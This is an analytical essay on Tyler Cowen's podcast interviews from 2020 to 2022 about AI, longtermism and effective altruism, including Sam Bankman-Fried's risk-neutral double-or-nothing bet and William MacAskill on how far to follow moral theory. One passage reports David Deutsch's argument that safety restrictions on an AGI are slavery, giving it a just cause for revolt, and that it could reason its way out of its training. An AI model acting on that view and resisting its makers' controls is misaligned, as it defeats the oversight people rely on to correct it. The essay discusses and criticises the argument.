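# Conversations with Tyler on AI and effective altruism, 2020–2022

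## The podcast, its host, and what its guests said about AI

Conversations with Tyler is an interview podcast hosted by Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, and produced by the university's Mercatus Center. A new episode comes out every other Wednesday with a full transcript and usually runs for about an hour. Most episodes have nothing to do with AI or moral philosophy, but Cowen took up both subjects several times between 2020 and 2022. The best known of these episodes are his conversations with the crypto entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, published on 9 March 2022, and the philosopher William MacAskill, published on 10 August 2022. Listeners went back to both after Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, collapsed that November.

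Bankman-Fried and MacAskill belonged to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good with money and careers. Both were also longtermists, who think improving the long-run future is a key moral priority because most people who will ever live may live then. Longtermists worry especially about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's potential. A war that killed a billion people would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild.

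Cowen asks short questions in quick succession, changes the subject without warning, and asks what he himself wants to know, whether or not the audience would have asked it. In a regular segment, he lists topics and the guest calls each one overrated or underrated; one guest got Philadelphia, Tolstoy and the threat of terrorism within a few minutes. Many of his follow-ups are provocations. He once asked an expert on forecasting whether giving forecasters "uppers" to make them more overconfident would do the world good. His questions are therefore poor evidence of his own views, which are better judged from occasions when someone else was asking the questions.

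### Cowen's view before 2020

One such occasion came in September 2018, a month before Cowen's book *Stubborn Attachments* was published. In the Conversations with Tyler episode *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments (BONUS)*, Wiblin, then director of research at the EA careers organisation 80,000 Hours, took Cowen through the book's argument and then attacked it.

The argument starts from compounding. Cowen borrows from the Chicago economist Frank Knight the idea of a Crusonia plant, an imaginary crop that goes on growing for ever, and proposes that a well-run modern economy is the nearest real thing. Small differences in the growth rate then become enormous ones. A single percentage point, compounded for a thousand years, is a factor of about 21,000. (Cowen's own illustration is that a rate one point lower over the past millennium would have left us all in extreme poverty.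 This is if anything too mild. Growth over that period averaged less than a point, so the economy would have shrunk.)

This matters only if people in the distant future count. Economists routinely discount future benefits by some percentage a year. Cowen accepts this when a firm is valuing a cash flow twenty years away, but he finds the results absurd when the method is applied to a whole society over centuries. At 7 per cent, a nickel today is worth as much as about $25 trillion five hundred years from now. He would use a rate of about zero for well-being, though not for money. One of his arguments is that if astronauts left at close to the speed of light and returned centuries later, hardly older, nobody would think their safety mattered less because their ship was faster.

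Together, these give the rule that society should maximise the rate of sustainable economic growth. Cowen thinks the rule also avoids the old problem that almost every policy leaves somebody worse off, and economists have no agreed way to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. But when one society has become three to five times richer than another, he takes it as obvious that the richer one is better. He limits the rule with rights, so that some acts, such as the torture and slaughter of babies, are wrong even if they would raise growth. He offers no theory of where rights come from and calls his remarks on them "a kind of placeholder".

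A longtermist could agree with nearly all of this, and Wiblin more or less did, but he and Cowen disagreed about what to do. Wiblin objected that many people already work on growth because they get paid for producing it, while few work on preventing a war between great powers. He also worried that technology was advancing faster than the institutions that have to govern it. Cowen replied that "sustainable" already covers survival, since an economy that goes to zero has failed by his standard too, and that societies that stay poor tend to get conquered. He had cut a good deal about existential risk from earlier drafts because other books had covered it, not because he had changed his mind. He also thought most recent growth came from better management rather than new machines, so institutions were, if anything, ahead of technology.

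His most practical reply was that nearly anyone can do something for growth, whereas he did not know what working against nuclear war "means operationally" for someone outside government. That is a fair point about most people, but it is weaker for the few who could choose either, whom Wiblin had asked about.

The underlying disagreement was about how much future there is. "I don't think we'll ever leave the galaxy," Cowen said, and perhaps not the solar system either. His main reason was war, though distance was also a factor. He argued that command of more energy means stronger weapons, that these eventually reach many hands, and that given enough time somebody uses them. He put the chance of a nuclear exchange between two countries within thirty years at easily 5 per cent. At that rate, the chance of at least one in a thousand years is about four in five. He did not think a single exchange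 would end civilisation, but he gave at least a 10 per cent chance of a collapse into something poor and violent within the next thousand years. He thought extinction very unlikely in the next hundred.

The value of reducing extinction risk depends on how long civilisation would otherwise last. If it would last ten thousand years, a span Cowen used as an illustration, cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point adds a hundred years of civilisation in expectation. If it would last a billion years, the same cut adds ten million. Economic growth can compete with reducing extinction risk only on the shorter estimate, and hardly anything else can compete on the longer one. Wiblin argued that even an unlikely escape from the galaxy should weigh heavily, because nearly all the matter and energy anyone could use lies outside it. Cowen answered that he would vote for the space budget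 but bet against such an escape.

This reply fails against an expected-value argument, which multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a future a hundred thousand times larger still counts for a hundred times as much as the future we are sure of. Cowen had used the same kind of reasoning a little earlier, when he said that if history has a 37 per cent chance of running downhill and a 63 per cent chance of progress, progress still dominates the calculation. He seems willing to multiply when the probabilities are middling but not when they are tiny. Many people share that instinct, though it needs a defence. In 2022 he would test Bankman-Fried on it with a gamble that repeatedly offers to double the world or lose it.

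Cowen's view of space had not changed by January 2022. In Conversations with Tyler's *Stewart Brand on Starting Things and Staying Curious (Ep. 142)*, Brand, who created the *Whole Earth Catalog*, said he doubted that people would go to the stars, and Cowen went further and called it impossible. Brand's interest in the long term did not come from EA. He co-founded the Long Now Foundation, which has been building a clock to run for ten thousand years, based on the idea that slow-moving things such as nature and culture hold most of the power while people pay attention to fast-moving ones. He had also lived through the peak oil and Y2K scares, and he called the "world-ending trope" a waste of mind. The record of failed doomsday predictions is a reason to doubt any particular doomsayer, but it is weaker evidence that the world is safe, because no one would survive to record a correct prediction.

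### Who came on, and who did not

Bankman-Fried and MacAskill were the only leading EA figures to appear as guests in these three years. Toby Ord and Holden Karnofsky did not appear, though people often associate them with the same discussions.

Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, published *The Precipice* in March 2020, which argues that existential risk is a central problem of our time. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six, with the largest part, one in ten, coming from AI whose aims diverge from ours. In 2018, Cowen had estimated at least a one in ten chance of a collapse over a thousand years. They therefore disagreed widely about how urgent the risk was, though both thought the far future mattered as much as the present. Ord discussed the book with 80,000 Hours and on Sam Harris's podcast *Making Sense*.

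Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote a series of blog posts in 2021 called "Most Important Century". He argued that AI able to do scientific research on its own could well arrive before 2100, and that the resulting burst of progress might determine what civilisation looks like for a very long time. His interviews about the series that year were with 80,000 Hours and Ezra Klein of the *New York Times*.

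### The arguments about AI

So the two writers who had put AI at the centre of the longtermist case were missing. Cowen himself had spoken of AI differently in 2018, listing it with the internet among the technologies that might set off the next spurt of growth and were "not quite here yet". He also worried about what governments would do with it, and ranked surveillance by facial and gait recognition among the two or three biggest issues in the world. When Wiblin suggested that intelligent machines might spread to the stars where humans could not, Cowen replied that we see no such machines arriving from elsewhere.

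In the years that followed, Cowen asked several guests the more modest question of how far a machine can stand in for human judgement. The first was Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania who had run tournaments for the US intelligence agencies in which volunteers put probabilities on political events. Tetlock had found that some of them, whom he called superforecasters, did consistently well. The two spoke in late March 2020, as the pandemic took hold, for Conversations with Tyler's *Philip E. Tetlock on Forecasting and Foraging as a Fox (Ep. 93)*. Cowen asked whether machine learning had made us much better at predicting social events, such as a recession or the number of deaths from the coronavirus.

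Tetlock's answer depended on base rates, meaning how often events of a given kind have happened before. A bank that screens credit card applicants has a vast record of past applicants, so a machine will beat a person at that task every time. Questions about the Syrian civil war or a settlement on Mars have no such record, and Tetlock saw no good evidence that machine intelligence could handle them. He also did not expect much from simply combining human and machine intelligence. Some years earlier, 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret* had presented him as building the best forecasting process ever from that combination, but by 2020 he was calling the work "trench warfare".

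Tetlock told Cowen that an algorithm pooling the forecasts in his 2012 tournament did better than 99.8 per cent of the people whose forecasts it used. He second-guessed it on some questions where he thought it too bold, and finished in the middle of the superforecasters. A related technique was to move the pooled estimate closer to certainty when people who normally disagree had come to agree. In a small COVID-19 tournament then under way, simply extrapolating the trend was proving hard to beat.

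This was mostly accurate for 2020, though Tetlock was wrong to doubt that machines had caught up at poker. A program called Pluribus had beaten professionals at the six-player game in 2019. He also did not foresee language models, which can read the news and reason from loose precedents, much as his volunteers did, whereas a credit-scoring model needs a table of similar cases. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, reported that superforecasters still beat the best language models on its ForecastBench test. At the rate the gap was closing, the models would catch up around the end of 2026.

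Byron Auguste's concern was that past cases are misleading, rather than lacking as they were for Tetlock. Auguste runs Opportunity@Work, a non-profit that tries to persuade American employers to stop requiring university degrees. By his figures, three-quarters of jobs for administrative assistants require a degree, although two-thirds of the people doing that work have none. In *Byron Auguste on Rewiring the U.S. Labor Market (Ep. 160)*, a September 2022 episode of Conversations with Tyler, Cowen asked him whether we should make much use of an AI system that predicted labour outcomes pretty well if nobody understood how it did so.

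Auguste thought it a terrible idea because such a system learns from what has happened to people. If employers have been rejecting capable applicants who lack degrees, the system will predict that people without degrees won't get these jobs. That prediction may be accurate, but it reflects the employers' habits rather than what the applicant can do. Auguste did not blame the AI, which in his view only "turbocharges" a human failure, and he could imagine good uses for it. Someone with 85 per cent of the skills for a job might have an AI helper cover the other 15 per cent and teach them those skills until they no longer needed it.

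Cowen made the good point that Auguste was telling employers they would raise their profits by hiring people without degrees, while also warning them against a tool that predicts outcomes. He asked about a system that predicted who would make money for the company. Auguste doubted that any firm could trace profits to individuals, since most work is teamwork. He added that Google, which had the most sophisticated staff data anywhere, had found that a degree explained nothing more once it had all the other information.

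Cowen and Auguste were to some extent talking about different programs. Auguste's argument seems to me decisive against a program that predicts who gets hired, but weaker against one that predicts who does well. The Google example helps Cowen in the second case, because a program with good performance data would show that the degree is worthless. A better reply for Auguste would have been that a company has performance records only for the people it hired. If it has never hired anyone without a degree, it would have to hire some to find out how they do, because more computing can't supply the missing data.

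In the June 2021 episode of Conversations with Tyler, David Deutsch, the Oxford physicist and pioneer of quantum computing, discussed artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could think about anything a human can. Tetlock and Auguste had discussed tools, but Deutsch held that an AGI would be a person, with no fundamental difference between it and a human.

Deutsch defines a person by the ability to create explanations. In his view, animals have knowledge, but their genes fixed most of it, and they copy the rest without understanding it. He described observations of wild gorillas that learn an elaborate series of hand movements for opening a difficult nut. A gorilla that has lost the use of its thumb still makes the thumb movement every time, though it no longer achieves anything. Squirrels on a concrete floor go through the motions of burying a nut. Humans also do many foolish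 things, he said, but they can give a reason when asked, though perhaps a stupid one. Cowen wondered how evolution, which works gradually, could have produced such a sharp break between animals and humans. Deutsch agreed that the change must have been gradual, and guessed that brains got better at holding learned behaviour until some of it became too complex to copy without working out what it was for.

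This led Deutsch to a warning about AI safety. He said people afraid of an AGI will try to install code that stops it from thinking certain thoughts, such as how many paper clips it could make today. The example alludes to a well-known thought experiment about a machine that pursues paper clips at everyone's expense. Deutsch called such restrictions slavery. He argued that they would make the machine much less creative, but that its remaining creativity would be just as dangerous and it would now have a just cause for revolt. He added that slaves often rebel and that these might be stronger than their masters.

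The middle of that argument is inconsistent. If creativity makes the machine dangerous, a machine with far less of it should be less dangerous, unless the block happens to leave the dangerous part intact. Cowen raised a different objection. He said nature has given humans drives for food, sex and status that most of us can hardly resist, and asked whether it would be acceptable to make an AI no more enslaved than that. Deutsch said yes, but denied that nature has enslaved anybody. He argued that people can overcome any inborn desire by thinking, and pointed to the men who were burned at the stake in Oxford for a doctrine hardly anyone now cares about.

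If so, an AGI could reason its way out of whatever its makers had instilled in it, whether through training or censorship, which is very close to Ord's worry. The two differ over the remedy. Deutsch would treat the AGI as a free person under the same laws as everyone else, but that is reassuring only if laws can restrain something much more powerful than the people enforcing them. His argument also depends on the machine being a person in his sense. A system that produces no explanations of its own is not a slave, however tightly its makers control it. The gorilla example suggests testing for this by removing the purpose of an action and seeing whether the creature stops.

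Deutsch is also far more hopeful than Cowen about how long civilization might last. He said Earth may be the only planet in the universe that pushes approaching asteroids away instead of drawing them in, and that it can do so because people have explanations. His later interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast has a segment titled "Contra Tyler Cowen on Civilizational Lifespan".

AI is nearly absent from Cowen's conversations with Bankman-Fried and MacAskill, the two where one would most expect it. Neither Cowen nor Bankman-Fried names it in theirs, and it comes up only twice, in passing, in MacAskill's. The date explains part of this, since ChatGPT was not released until 30 November 2022. In January 2020 Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, talked on the show about Wittgenstein, board games and how to spot talent; he returned in 2023 for *Reid Hoffman on the Possibilities of AI (Ep. 183)*.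 But the date cannot be the whole explanation, because Ord and Karnofsky had made their case well before ChatGPT. Cowen seems to have cared less about which dangers longtermists ranked highest than about whether the moral theory behind the ranking was sound, and his questions were about the theory.

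## Sam Bankman-Fried, March 2022: risk-neutral ethics and the double-or-nothing bet

Bankman-Fried was in his twenties when he and Cowen recorded *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (Conversations with Tyler, 2022) on 6 January. He ran FTX and had also founded the trading firm Alameda Research. He had made his first fortune by exploiting Bitcoin's higher price in some places, such as Japan. Much of the episode, which came out on 9 March, is about trading, management, crypto regulation and where to find the best French fries. They discuss moral philosophy only briefly, in the middle.

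He had grown up with the subject as the son of two Stanford law professors. Cowen pictured him at 14, arguing over moral puzzles with his mother, a well-known consequentialist (someone who judges acts by their results). Bankman-Fried saw trading and utilitarian ethics as requiring the same way of thinking. In both, he thought, the world is messy and you will always leave something out, but you can still put a number on each option and pick the highest.

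### Founders, coordinators and the next million

Cowen asked whether donors like Bankman-Fried and Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker funded by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had left effective altruism more short of people than of money. Bankman-Fried thought this was only partly true. The movement had far more money than before, but he thought it could put billions a year to excellent use, and he suspected that people who saw no use for it had not thought hard enough. He also found "people" too vague an answer, since the movement had plenty of members who didn't know what to do with their lives. Cowen suggested that such people might be acceptable as a project's 17th employee but would never start one. Bankman-Fried agreed that people who start something and take the blame if it fails were among the scarcest.

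Bankman-Fried then added that a new project needs money, a founder, staff and an idea, and that all of these may exist without anyone bringing them together. "So, coordinators are scarce?" Cowen asked. Bankman-Fried agreed, though he thought it a risky job to choose, because a coordinator with nothing to coordinate looks rather lame. He had in mind somebody who announces that a project is happening tomorrow in Redwood City and guarantees that the money and the founder will be there, after which everyone turns up. When he described the same problem to 80,000 Hours in April, his example was a funder who asks where the founder is while the founder asks whether there is any funding.

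The announcement only works if people believe it, and they will believe it more readily from the person who owns the money. So a large donor is unusually well placed to coordinate, and Bankman-Fried told 80,000 Hours that his foundation meant to try. He thought the shortage of founders extended beyond altruists. In *Sam Bankman-Fried*, a mid-2022 podcast interview, Dwarkesh Patel raised Bankman-Fried's answer to Cowen, and Bankman-Fried said that he also knew of promising business ideas with nobody to lead them.

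Cowen asked Bankman-Fried where he would give his next million dollars. He chose pandemic preparedness because, he said, COVID-19 had exposed how badly the world responds and nothing had improved since. The next disease might be much more lethal, which would make a year's wait for a vaccine far too long. When pressed for a specific recipient, he named Guarding Against Pandemics, which lobbied Washington to spend more on preparedness, and volunteered that his brother was heavily involved in it. He reasoned that a dollar of effective lobbying could bring in much more than a dollar of public money. That is plausible but hard to rely on. By the 80,000 Hours interview, the Senate bill that he had hoped would provide a couple of billion dollars of pandemic spending looked likely to fail. He also wanted to fund vaccine stockpiles and early detection systems that could start work within days of an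 outbreak, but had no organisation to name.

### Births and Swiss cows

Cowen then asked Bankman-Fried whether he was "a fairly pure Benthamite utilitarian", and he said he was. Benthamite utilitarianism, named after the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, is the view that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total of pleasure minus pain. Cowen began asking about the implications of this view.

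If only total happiness matters, a new person's happiness counts as much as an existing person's. Cowen pointed out that it costs little to get people to have more children and a great deal to make anyone live longer, so a Benthamite should not spend much on life extension. Bankman-Fried agreed, and said this was why research on life extension did not excite him. He was hesitant in explaining why birth subsidies were not the priority instead. He said that extra births might at some point displace other births, and that companies get chaotic as they grow and perhaps countries do too. Cowen added that the best-governed countries tend to have fewer than 20 million people. Bankman-Fried also said that a baby takes about 25 years to have much effect on the world, which is too late if the next 20 or 30 years are the crucial ones. Whether they are depends on when one expects "earth-changing technology",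 the closest he came in this conversation to mentioning AI. These are all practical doubts, not objections to the idea that replacing people is as good as saving them.

Cowen asked whether a Benthamite should eat happy cows and ban factory farms, since the cows he had seen in Switzerland looked happy and exist only because people eat them. Bankman-Fried, a vegan, had no objection in principle. He had once spent six months trying to give up meat gradually, and would stand in the cafeteria for four minutes considering the vegetarian dishes before ordering a steak and cheese sandwich. A flat rule against meat worked because it spared him the decision. He didn't want to spend half an hour at dinner working out whether an animal's life had been worth living, and almost no meat on sale came from happy animals anyway.

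Cowen asked whether eating Swiss cows was a moral imperative, and Bankman-Fried replied only that it was allowed. But on his theory, a happy cow that would not otherwise have lived is a gain. That implies a duty to eat the beef, with little to weigh against it except the bother of checking that the cows were happy.

### The bet

Cowen next asked whether a Benthamite should be risk-neutral about social welfare, which means ranking gambles by expected value alone, however likely total loss is. Bankman-Fried said yes, and that he felt very strongly about it. Cowen then offered him a game with a 51 per cent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 per cent chance of everything disappearing. He asked whether Bankman-Fried would play it, and whether he would keep playing, double or nothing.

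"I'm assuming these are noninteracting universes," Bankman-Fried said. He reasoned that if the second Earth were in our own universe, people might have colonised it eventually anyway, so the copy would not double the value. Cowen told him to hold that constant. Bankman-Fried asked how anyone could know that the offer was genuine, then agreed to "take the pure hypothetical". Cowen asked how likely it was that anything would be left after repeated play: "Don't I just St. Petersburg paradox you into nonexistence?" Bankman-Fried said that this would not necessarily happen. "Maybe you St. Petersburg paradox into an enormously valuable existence."

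In the transcript, Bankman-Fried never quite says that he would play, though his answer on risk neutrality commits him to playing. *A Missing Piece of the SBF Puzzle* (Haghani and White, 2022) gives a version in which he answers "yeah", but that word doesn't appear at that point in the transcript.

Bankman-Fried apologised for being a "party pooper" with his caveats, but they matter a good deal. The bet is only just favourable, since a 51 per cent chance of two worlds is worth 1.02 worlds. If the second Earth added 95 per cent as much value as the first, the gamble would be worth slightly less than keeping what we have. He would also refuse if he thought there was a 3 per cent chance that the offer was a trick and accepting it would end the world. A risk-neutral utilitarian could therefore turn down almost any real offer of this kind. But Cowen was right to set the caveats aside, because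 he was asking about the theory.

### Why a risk-neutral player never stops

Suppose the world today is worth 1. After n rounds, there is a 0.51^n chance that 2^n worlds exist, and otherwise nothing is left, so the expected value is 1.02^n.

| Rounds | Chance that anything survives | Worlds if it does | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 100 | 6 × 10^-30 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 7.2 |

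Suppose the player has been lucky and now has W worlds. If he stops, he keeps W. If he plays once more, he has 1.02W in expectation. This is larger than W for any W, so he has no more reason to stop after the hundredth win than after the first. Any plan to quit after a set number of rounds looks worse to him than quitting one round later.

If he never quits, though, he will lose everything with probability one, on average after about two rounds, because the chance of surviving n rounds falls towards zero as n grows. The expected value of stopping after n rounds rises without limit, but the value of never stopping is zero. Bankman-Fried's "enormously valuable existence" has zero probability if the player keeps playing, as Cowen had specified. It is possible if the number of rounds is fixed, although the chance of surviving even ten rounds is only 1 in 840.

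Philosophers already knew of puzzles with this structure. In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) imagine Donald Trump in Purgatory, where God offers him two days in Heaven in return for one day in Hell. He accepts, but as he leaves Hell the next evening, God makes the same offer again. Trump accepts every time and spends eternity in Hell. On their account, none of his choices was irrational, but he would have been saved if he could have bound himself in advance to stop. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, thinks this is too lenient on the decision rule, and that leading people to disaster when they cannot bind themselves should count against it.

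Binding helps less in Cowen's game. If Trump commits himself to a thousand days in Hell, he is sure of two thousand in Heaven afterwards, but a risk-neutral player who commits himself to a thousand rounds is almost certain to destroy the world, and would still have preferred 1,001. The problem also arises in a finite game. If Cowen had offered exactly a hundred rounds, risk neutrality would have recommended playing all of them.

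One defence is that we are bad at imagining large numbers. *Flipping Out*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that our intuitions about such bets are terrible and that the paradox disappears once we accept the premise in full. This is a partly convincing reply to people who reject the ten-round game, since nobody has a feel for how good 1,024 Earths would be. But it doesn't justify playing forever, because a player who never stops ends up with no Earths, and we don't need to imagine large numbers to see that this is bad.

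### The original St. Petersburg game, and infinity

Cowen was using the name "St. Petersburg" loosely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* describes the standard game, in which someone flips a fair coin until it first comes up heads and pays the player $2^n, where n is the number of flips. The player has a half chance of $2, a quarter chance of $4, an eighth chance of $8, and so on. Each of the infinitely many possibilities adds one dollar to the expected value, so the expected value is infinite and a risk-neutral gambler should pay any price to play. The philosopher Ian Hacking, quoted in the encyclopedia, guessed that "few of us would pay even $25". Nicolaus Bernoulli raised the problem in 1713.

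In both games, most of the expected value comes from outcomes that rarely happen. Bernoulli's gambler decides once whether to play, can lose only the entry fee, and collects his winnings when the run of tails ends. Cowen's player, however, has to decide again every round, for a small and finite expected gain, and loses everything when his winning streak ends.

Cowen then asked whether Benthamite utilitarianism had any implications that Bankman-Fried could not accept. He would not name one, but he said the theory gets "really wacky" when infinity is involved. If infinite happiness is possible, any act with some chance of bringing it about has infinite expected value. A one-in-two chance then comes out no better than a one-in-a-billion chance, so comparing expected values no longer shows which act to choose. He knew of nobody who had thought about this and come away happy, and Cowen recalled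 that the philosopher Derek Parfit had once told him the same. Bankman-Fried did not dismiss the problem, which he called "a relevant unknown". It is odd that the double-or-nothing bet had troubled him so little, since a game in which one always plays another round already involves infinity.

### Money and the whole world

The traditional answer to the St. Petersburg paradox is that the more money people have, the less an extra dollar does for them. If every doubling of wealth adds the same amount of satisfaction, utility is the logarithm of wealth. The logarithm falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, so nobody with this utility would stake everything. If Cowen's game allowed partial stakes, such a player would stake the fraction f of his wealth that maximises 0.51 log(1 + f) + 0.49 log(1 − f). That fraction is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, or 2 per cent. With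 a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the example in *The Kelly Criterion*, he would stake 20 per cent.

Gamblers know this as the Kelly rule, from a 1956 paper. It is slow. With a 51 per cent chance of winning each round, a typical player would need about 3,500 rounds to double his holdings. But he would almost certainly get there, and over a long enough series he would almost certainly finish ahead of anyone who always staked a different fraction. For that reason, the post *On Kelly and altruism* argues that the rule is not about utility functions. None of this would persuade a risk-neutral player, who cares about the average over all possible outcomes, including the extremely lucky ones. The logarithm also gives a strange answer for the world as a whole, because it implies that no finite gain could justify even a tiny chance of losing everything.

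Bankman-Fried had explained why he would bet more than the Kelly criterion recommends in a December 2020 Twitter thread, which Haghani and White reproduce. He imagined a bet that wins one time in ten and pays 10,000 times the stake. Under Kelly, someone with $100,000 should bet $10,000, but he would bet more like $50,000 because his utility was "closer to linear". A consumer soon runs out of things worth buying, but a donor is adding to the trillions that the world spends anyway, so the difference between giving a thousand dollars and a million hardly affects how much good the next dollar does.

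This is a good argument, and he repeated it in April, when he told 80,000 Hours that the world had room for at least $100 billion of useful giving. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, said that swapping $10 billion for an even chance of $20 billion or nothing would be madness for an individual but "not so crazy" for an altruist, and Bankman-Fried completely agreed. He had started FTX on the same reasoning. He put its chance of any success at 20 per cent, which made him the most optimistic person at the company, but he went ahead because success would be worth so much.

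The argument does not justify taking Cowen's bet. It works because a donor's fortune is small compared with everything else, so if he loses it, other donors carry on. When the stake is the whole world, nothing else is left, and the calculation in Bankman-Fried's own Twitter thread reduces to the ordinary logarithm, under which the best stake is 2 per cent. To justify the bet, he needed a separate claim, that welfare has no diminishing returns and that we should gamble with it accordingly. "More good is more good," he told 80,000 Hours. But one can agree that two Earths are twice as good as one and still prefer one for certain to a 51 per cent chance of two.

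Patel asked Bankman-Fried whether it matters if a donor's projects tend to succeed or fail together. "Expected value is expected value," Bankman-Fried said. He gave the example of two drugs, each with an even chance of saving one person, the first in Bangladesh and the second in Mexico. Neither patient cares whether the other drug works in the same cases as theirs. That seems right for two patients, but it leaves out what happens when everyone depends on the same bet. If each person on Earth had a separate coin, with a 51 per cent chance of gaining a double and a 49 per cent chance of vanishing, there would almost certainly be about 58 billion people after a hundred rounds. With one coin for everybody, there would almost certainly be no one. A risk-neutral player has no preference between the two games because the expected number of people is the same.

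Considering the bet from each person's point of view does not help Bankman-Fried's case either. Everyone now alive would face a 49 per cent chance of death in the first round and would gain nothing from a win, since the new Earth appears somewhere else with other people on it. The bet is attractive only if those other people count as better off for existing. Bankman-Fried had already accepted this when he agreed, in response to Cowen's earlier questions, that births could replace longer lives.

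### Whether he qualified the view

He softened his position somewhat in other interviews that year, mostly on method. He told 80,000 Hours that the best strategies for doing good will probably fail, and that the movement should almost celebrate people whose sensible long shots don't work out. He also agreed with Wiblin that one should accept some risk of doing harm as long as there is no high chance of catastrophe. He said of nuclear war that you can't go back "after the world blows up", but he was arguing for funding prevention quickly and did not connect the point with gambling.

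Patel asked Bankman-Fried whether he hedged against the possibility that utilitarianism was false. He said he did so only slightly, because he had not heard many convincing proposals for what he should do differently. His doubts had given him a little more sympathy for projects with "moderately more robust impact", which would still do some good if our picture of the universe or of ethics turned out to be wrong. That is a precaution against bad estimates, and someone can take it and still be entirely risk-neutral about good ones. The $50,000 in his Twitter example is a larger concession, since someone whose utility was really linear would have staked the full $100,000, but that example concerned his own money. In these interviews he never took back what he had told Cowen about the world, and Cowen put the same bet to MacAskill in August.

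### Hidden leverage

After discussing infinity, Cowen and Bankman-Fried turned to crypto. Cowen's blog post announcing the episode, *My Conversation with the excellent Sam Bankman-Fried*, quoted a passage on the pricing of Dogecoin and Tesla shares and left out the double-or-nothing bet. In the interview, Cowen also asked about leverage, the use of borrowed money to take larger positions. He said he had learned that nearly every institution contains some leverage that is hard to see, and that you don't understand the institution until you have found it. He asked where it was in decentralised finance (DeFi), in which people lend and trade through programs on a public blockchain.

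Bankman-Fried began with 2008, when banks had made unreported private swaps with one another and no one could add up the total. He said crypto had similar swaps and loans, arranged privately off the exchanges, and that some of this leverage was "dubiously accounted-for". It was unclear whether this belonged to DeFi, since such deals touched every part of crypto. DeFi's own records were public, but people were watching them only "halfheartedly". Loans could also be built on other loans. His example was DAI, a coin meant to stay worth a dollar and backed by other crypto assets whose prices move. A borrower could pledge DAI as collateral for another loan.

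Bankman-Fried's answer was competent, but FTX was a company with private accounts, and reading a blockchain would not have revealed what it owed or to whom. Neither man brought up FTX's own books.

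## William MacAskill, August 2022: how far to follow moral theory

William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and a co-founder of effective altruism, recorded *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism, Moral Progress, and Cultural Innovation* (2022) for Conversations with Tyler on 7 July. The episode came out on 10 August, six days before *What We Owe the Future*, his book on longtermism. Cowen began by asking which inefficient thing he loved most. MacAskill chose ScotsCare, a charity set up in the early 17th century for poor Scots in London, who were then struggling immigrants. The charity still operates, although London is now richer than much of Scotland. Cowen asked whether this fondness made him a pluralist, who believes there are several independent sources of moral reasons, rather than a utilitarian.

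MacAskill said utilitarianism is the view he most likes to argue for in seminars, because he thinks academics undervalue it. But he puts only some of his belief in it, spreads the rest over other moral theories, and looks for a compromise between them. Cowen objected that this is pluralism. MacAskill granted that it looks much the same in practice, but said a pluralist thinks the moral truth itself is messy, whereas he thinks it may be simple and that we don't yet know what it is. In the same way, a doctor who can't tell which of two diseases a patient has may choose a drug that treats both, without believing that the patient has both.

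### The train to crazy town

Cowen then asked how to judge the lives of wild animals, which may live in terror and yet want to stay alive. MacAskill thinks only conscious experience makes a life good or bad, so he finds it unclear whether wild animals' lives are worth living. The answer may depend on whether ants are conscious, since they have so many of the neurons found in wild animals. Cowen suggested that on this view humans should perhaps spend their time destroying nature, and pointed out that we have very effective bombs. MacAskill agreed that the theory could imply this, but said anyone willing to follow theory so far should care much more about the future, which is far bigger than nature. He also said he would not pave over the jungle based on such a shaky estimate.

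Cowen said this was verging on the absurd. He argued that utilitarianism works for middle-scale questions, such as whether rent control or tariffs do any good. It fails for one person's life, because people give extra moral weight to themselves and their own, and for huge questions such as humans against nature. He seems to have meant this as more than a provocation, since he quoted the passage at length when he announced the episode in Marginal Revolution's *My excellent Conversation with Will MacAskill* (2022).

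MacAskill answered by comparing moral philosophy to a "train to crazy town". Moral philosophers start from common intuitions and try to fit them into simpler theories, and each step takes them further from common sense. The phrase came from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy. The post *When to get off the train to crazy town* quotes her version, in which people who care mostly about present problems get off before the argument for working only on existential risk, while longtermists stay on.

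MacAskill stops following moral theory when it has to deal with infinite value, which Bankman-Fried had also found hard to handle. His example was a one-in-a-trillion chance of a God who could create infinite value, which a strict maximiser would have to put before every finite good. Cowen compared following a theory to riding a train and asked why MacAskill didn't get off "at stop 2, not stop 17."

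MacAskill thought each case needed its own judgement, and he defended concern for wild animals as only a few steps from common sense. People care about their pets' welfare, and an animal's welfare doesn't matter less because it was born in the wild. So if it is worth spending money on pets, it may be worth spending some on wild animals too. This is a good reply to the charge of absurdity because it begins with something nearly everyone accepts. MacAskill could make this argument and still say that meddling with ecosystems tends to backfire.

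He also admitted that when he acts in the real world he relies heavily on common sense, and can't always tell whether he has a sophisticated utilitarian reason for it. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell has since offered one in *The train to crazy town* (2026). He recommends following abstract arguments freely but keeping to ordinary moral rules in practice, because people who calculate that breaking a rule would do good are so often wrong. This is a reason to distrust one's own calculations, so it doesn't help with a thought experiment in which the odds are given.

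### Where the reasoning is supposed to break

MacAskill's main objection to Cowen was about where to stop following moral theory. Saving ten lives is better than saving one, and most people would also choose an even chance of saving ten over the certainty of saving one. If this way of thinking fails at some scale, he asked, is it at a thousand lives, a million or a billion? He could see nothing "qualitatively different" between these numbers.

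Cowen doesn't need an exact number, just as heaps of sand exist even though no particular grain turns a few grains into a heap. *Getting on a different train*, a 2022 essay about this exchange, borrows a point from the philosopher Bernard Williams that we can have good reason to draw a line somewhere without having good reason to draw it at any particular place.

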